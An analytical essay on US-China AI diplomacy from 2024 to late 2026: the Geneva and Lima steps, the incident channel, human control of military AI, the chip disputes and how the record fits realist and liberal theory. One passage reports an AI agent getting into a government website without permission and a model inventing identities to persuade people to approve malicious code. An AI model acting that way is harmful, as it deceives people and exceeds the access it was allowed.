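Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Delegations met once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but issued no joint statement, and neither government reported any decisions. In separate accounts, both governments called the discussion constructive. The Americans said they had also raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested American restrictions on their AI industry.

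A more lasting result came six months later at a summit in Lima, where on November 16, 2024, the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for prudence in developing military AI. Both governments published the statement in nearly the same words, so it is the best documented of the steps.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still analyse radar data, suggest targets or advise a president who had ten minutes to respond to an apparent attack. An order prompted by a faulty program would still comply with the statement, because a human would have given it. The two governments also did not agree on a way to check compliance. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop", so the statement added little to its commitments, and the main news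 was that China had joined in.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing wants to build on the statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and proposes that Washington and Beijing agree on red lines instead.

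The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. Trump had replaced Biden in January 2025, and nothing agreed in Geneva or Lima obliged the new administration to continue.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Afterwards China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments, aisafetychina reported. The ministry gave no agenda.

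American officials gave more detail, but only from their own side. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", which would include terrorists and criminals. He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, a timetable Beijing did not confirm, but they began about four months later. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", and when asked what kind, he answered "standard guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

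Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a wider agenda. He wanted the two countries to compete at making AI safe and to "check brakes before setting off". His metaphor could cover the danger that a government or company might lose control of its own systems, as well as misuse by terrorists and criminals. An agenda limited to terrorists and criminals would leave out that loss of control.

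The two governments also described their general relationship differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of May 17 called for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compared the two sides' accounts and found that Washington publicized deals and Beijing a doctrine. By September, China's wording was "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of September 26, which summarized that month's visit, had only "Fair and Reciprocal". Chinese diplomats commonly use "respect" to mean that Washington should accept China's political system and its position on Taiwan, so Beijing probably added the word deliberately.

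### Washington, September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under Trump on the weekend before Xi's state visit. It took place alongside trade talks, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid, in-depth and constructive. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva delegations, but this time Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side. Economic officials can trade concessions across subjects, as Keohane would expect, but they may also treat safety as something to bargain with.

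After the visit, which ran from September 23 to 25, each government published a short passage on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
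| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The two passages match closely except for the name of the technology. The American term, "super intelligence", is misleading because it is just Trump's name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use this term. But the Chinese government kept writing "AI", as did the state news agency Xinhua in *Urgent* (2026). Beijing may have agreed only that the Americans could use their own term.

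As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the trip had produced no formal AI agreement. The passages published hours later were parallel statements that set no limits on AI. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, the governments did agree to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the ministry's statement light on details. The memorandum concerns military crises in general, but it could matter for AI because a malfunctioning military system might cause such a crisis.

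After the visit, China called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### What the incident channel could do

Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, has warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. The channel is meant to prevent this, but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that, as of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

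Two cases from 2026 show why the threshold matters. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without permission. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Neither case involved an attack on China, but Chinese officials might well want to know about such behavior by an American model. American companies might not want them to know, since a full report would also describe what the model can do.

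The timing of a warning matters too. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network, and Beijing thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely. Washington then calls to say it was an accident. It would certainly say so if that were true, but suppose it would also say so four times in five after a real attack. The chance that it was an attack is now:

(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

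The call has hardly changed anything. Now suppose Washington calls before Beijing has noticed the intrusion. An attacker would rarely give up surprise in this way, say one time in twenty, while a government that had suffered an accident might manage it half the time. The chance of an attack falls to:

(0.5 × 0.05)/(0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.09

An early warning is therefore much more convincing than an explanation afterward. But the US government can give one only if American companies quickly detect and report the accident, and if officials already know that it is serious enough to pass on. Without an agreed threshold, they might spend so long deciding whether to call that the warning is no longer early.

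### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech on November 10. He said the two sides would exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the United States extended its chip controls to data centres abroad.

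*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the official Chinese account, contains one sentence on AI safety. Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, but the account attributes the statement on AI safety to Xi alone. It mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions made by AI.

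Headlines announcing an agreement on "minimum guardrails" refer to a phrase that Trump used, but did not define, in an interview with NBC that day. He said he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

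Bessent supplied the claim about military decisions on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne quotes three versions of it:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched" without a human being involved.

The broadest of these would apply even to a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile, where waiting for a person might be fatal. The narrowest would let AI choose every target once a general had approved the operation. Bessent also mentioned "other safeguards" without naming them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

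If Bessent's account is right, the leaders went well beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. They may have said more in private than Xinhua reported, or Bessent may have given a military meaning to Xi's general remark about human control. Until Beijing publishes something similar, Bessent's account is weaker evidence of an agreement than the narrower Lima statement.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November, as both governments had promised. The round was still pending on November 17, and neither government appears to have announced since then that it took place. They may count the Shenzhen discussions as that round, have met without publicity, or be late. The AI commitments are not known to have changed in early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to discuss tariffs and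 the trade truce.

| Step | Where both governments' accounts agree | What one side added | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | They held constructive talks | American complaints about misuse; Chinese complaints about restrictions | Any further meeting |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing of substance | AI's part in warning and advice |
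| Beijing, May 2026 | The two countries would discuss AI | American aim of keeping models from non-state actors | Agenda and participants |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | American claim that both would say "super intelligence" | Which incidents to report, and to whom |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The two countries should cooperate on AI | "Minimum guardrails" (Trump); humans in military decisions (Bessent) | Nearly everything |

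The dialogue and the incident channel count as negotiated because both governments helped to shape them and neither seems to have faced a penalty for refusing. They are also shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense, because they don't require either country to change how it builds, sells or uses AI.

### Amodei's essay and the first replies

The dialogue began during an argument about whether AI development should slow down. On September 12, 2026, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted cooperation with China and tighter limits on its chips, and warned that Chinese companies might otherwise pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk" (quoted in ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

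The two requests are consistent if one accepts Amodei's view of the danger. An American company that slowed down would lose part of its lead, and it could more easily risk that if the lead were larger. If China had fewer chips, it would also gain less by racing while the Americans were careful. To a Chinese official, however, the same plan would mean agreeing to restraint while a rival took away China's means of catching up, with no assurance that the rival would stay restrained once it was safely ahead.

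Beijing replied within two days. On September 14, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun issued what *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) called a sharp rebuke. The article notes that the essay had presented AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments, and concludes that Beijing wants an equal role in setting standards. The same day, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the Global Times, reported that Chinese experts urged Americans to stop treating technological progress as a contest with one winner, arguing that a winner would still face the risks.

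*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, makes a similar argument, and Amodei would probably agree with much of it. Amodei and the Chinese experts disagreed about who should restrain whom. He wanted to limit China's access to chips as well as the pace of development, while they wanted the United States to give up the idea of a race.

According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump at first called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, while the Chinese leadership and state media called the same warnings "fearmongering" designed to keep America ahead. This suspicion is a serious obstacle to mutual restraint, because neither government will believe the other is afraid if it thinks the warnings are a trick.

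Both leaders had softened their language by the time they met. On September 24, Xi spoke of jointly guarding against "the misuse or malicious use of AI". Trump still said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, but he accepted the incident channel.

### Who sets the rules

On September 23 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, briefed the UN Security Council. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a global alert system, which drew two objections at the UN that month. Pakistan warned that safety rules could be used to deny technology to others, and Trump rejected global control of AI altogether.

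Pakistan objects to countries being left out. A developing country without its own chip industry might support safety tests but still fear that failing one would cut it off from chips or models. Trump was defending American freedom of action. A bilateral channel with Beijing lets Washington decide what it reports, whereas a UN body might form its own position on what American companies should disclose.

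Chinese experts disagree about how far other countries should be involved in AI governance. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote in May that it must not become a closed club and has to include developing countries. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank in Beijing, argued that only China and the United States can lead the world towards an effective framework. Beijing's policy reflects both views. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July and then negotiated the incident channel with Washington alone.

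Some Americans see China's proposals for global rules as part of the competition. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes Chinese diplomats as on an offensive at the UN. In this view, a rule that spreads technology to developing countries might also spread Chinese models and standards. Chinese officials make nearly the same complaint about American safety rules. Both suspicions can be justified, because a government may sincerely want safer AI and also prefer rules that favour its own companies.

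Cai added that China would exchange information on incidents and tests but would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defined alone. Cai also said that security should not become an excuse for restricting cloud services or open models. These conditions apply directly to the chip controls. Six months later, the United States restricted China's use of overseas cloud computing for security reasons.

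### The charge of copying

American officials complain in turn that Chinese companies take abilities from American models instead of developing them. In April 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI through distillation, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) adds that in November 2025 Anthropic accused Beijing of using Claude to automate parts of an espionage campaign.

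Chinese officials reject such accusations as unfounded attacks on the country's AI industry. Defenders of Chinese developers can add that distillation is a standard technique, that American companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking, and that many Chinese companies let anyone download their models. American companies would reply that their terms of service forbid using their models to build competitors, and that anyone who opens thousands of false accounts to get around this ban knows that it applies. Some Chinese developers have progressed more slowly since American companies improved their defences, which suggests that distillation mattered but cannot show how much.

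The dispute affects the safety talks because both sides would have to share information. Methods for testing a model's hacking ability, for example, include realistic tasks that a developer could use to train a model to hack better. An American official who believes that Chinese companies copy systematically will hesitate to share these tasks. Chinese officials have a similar reason for caution when Americans ask how Chinese models behave. Axios notes that the talks are also harder because both countries are testing AI for cyberattacks they might use against each other.

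The two sides disagree about why they are talking. Bessent said in May that the Americans could discuss guardrails with the Chinese because the Chinese were "substantially behind us", in remarks quoted in The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Each account lets a government tell its public that the other side is negotiating because it is weaker. This may make the talks easier to defend at home, but negotiators who believe their own side's account will expect concessions that the other side sees no reason to make.

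### How much the talks should attempt

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices without negotiation. They would limit it to shared problems such as cyber threats, AI help with making weapons, and unreliable systems, and would leave export controls, open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, because they think the Geneva talks stalled partly over the mix of officials and experts.

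This plan avoids the verification problem because it involves no promises that need checking. It also lets specialists do useful work while their governments argue about trade. But Beijing may not accept the agenda. Chinese officials used the Geneva meeting to protest against American restrictions, and the 2026 talks began alongside trade negotiations in which chips are an issue.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment favours a series of narrow deals. Unlike an exchange of practices, a deal creates an obligation, so each government could learn whether the other keeps its word. If one deal failed, the others could continue. The obvious candidates are deals that fill gaps in the existing commitments, for example by listing incidents that each side must report within a fixed number of hours. Xiao similarly calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests joint or parallel exercises, talks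 on terminology and an incident mechanism, so experts in both countries already support limited steps.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, has the more ambitious aim of pacing frontier AI development. If the greatest danger is the speed of AI progress, sharing test methods will not remove it, and narrow deals may take too long. But pacing would require the two countries, which have not yet published a definition of an incident, to agree on a speed, check it in each other's data centres and decide what to do about cheating.

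Chris McGuire also wants narrow talks, but for a different reason. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety and argues that only maximum pressure through export controls will change its calculations. Unlike MacCarthy and Schonander, who would keep the controls out of the talks, McGuire would use them to make the talks worthwhile.

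They disagree about how Beijing responds to pressure, and there is little evidence on the question. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the November chip rule, so tighter controls do not necessarily end the dialogue, as McGuire's critics might fear they would. But Beijing published no new commitment afterwards. The evidence would be stronger if China had offered something specific on safety in return for chips, or had withdrawn from the incident channel because of the controls, but neither has happened publicly.

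Much of the disagreement over scope stems from different expectations about when dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expects them in ten years can begin with test methods and add obligations later, while someone who expects them in two has to ask for limits now, even though the political conditions are poor. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

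### How the record fits the theories

Realists can explain most of what the agreements leave out. The two governments agreed where neither would lose an advantage, and avoided limits on chips or training that would affect the balance of power. The United States kept tightening its controls during the talks. Mearsheimer would expect agreements like these, which leave each state free to pursue its advantage. The long gap after Geneva also fits the realist account, because a change of president was enough to end the talks.

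Liberal theorists can explain why the rivals agreed on anything during a trade war and a dispute over stolen technology. Both governments face the risks of terrorists with dangerous models and accidents that look like attacks, and they began with small, repeatable steps, as Keohane's theory suggests they would. They have also started to build routines. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw September's emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship more durable than the two presidents' personal diplomacy. But such routines are not yet strong if a regular meeting can pass without either government saying whether it was held.

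The realist prediction that near-equals will bargain is harder to judge. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that briefly seemed to erase the American lead, came out in July 2026, two months after the presidents agreed to hold talks. Its release cannot explain that decision, although it may have made Washington more interested in the incident channel. Beijing and Washington also disagree about which of them is stronger, so it is hard to say what balance of power the agreements reflect.

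Both theories predicted something like the incident channel, since it requires little of either side and gives neither an advantage. Its creation is therefore weak evidence for either one. The record also covers only one pair of countries over two years, and Trump's unusual warmth towards Xi could explain some of it without either theory. Realists would find it much harder to explain a limit that required both countries to give something up, and that both kept after one of them had a chance to gain an advantage. Liberals would have more trouble explaining a real emergency in which neither government used the channel.
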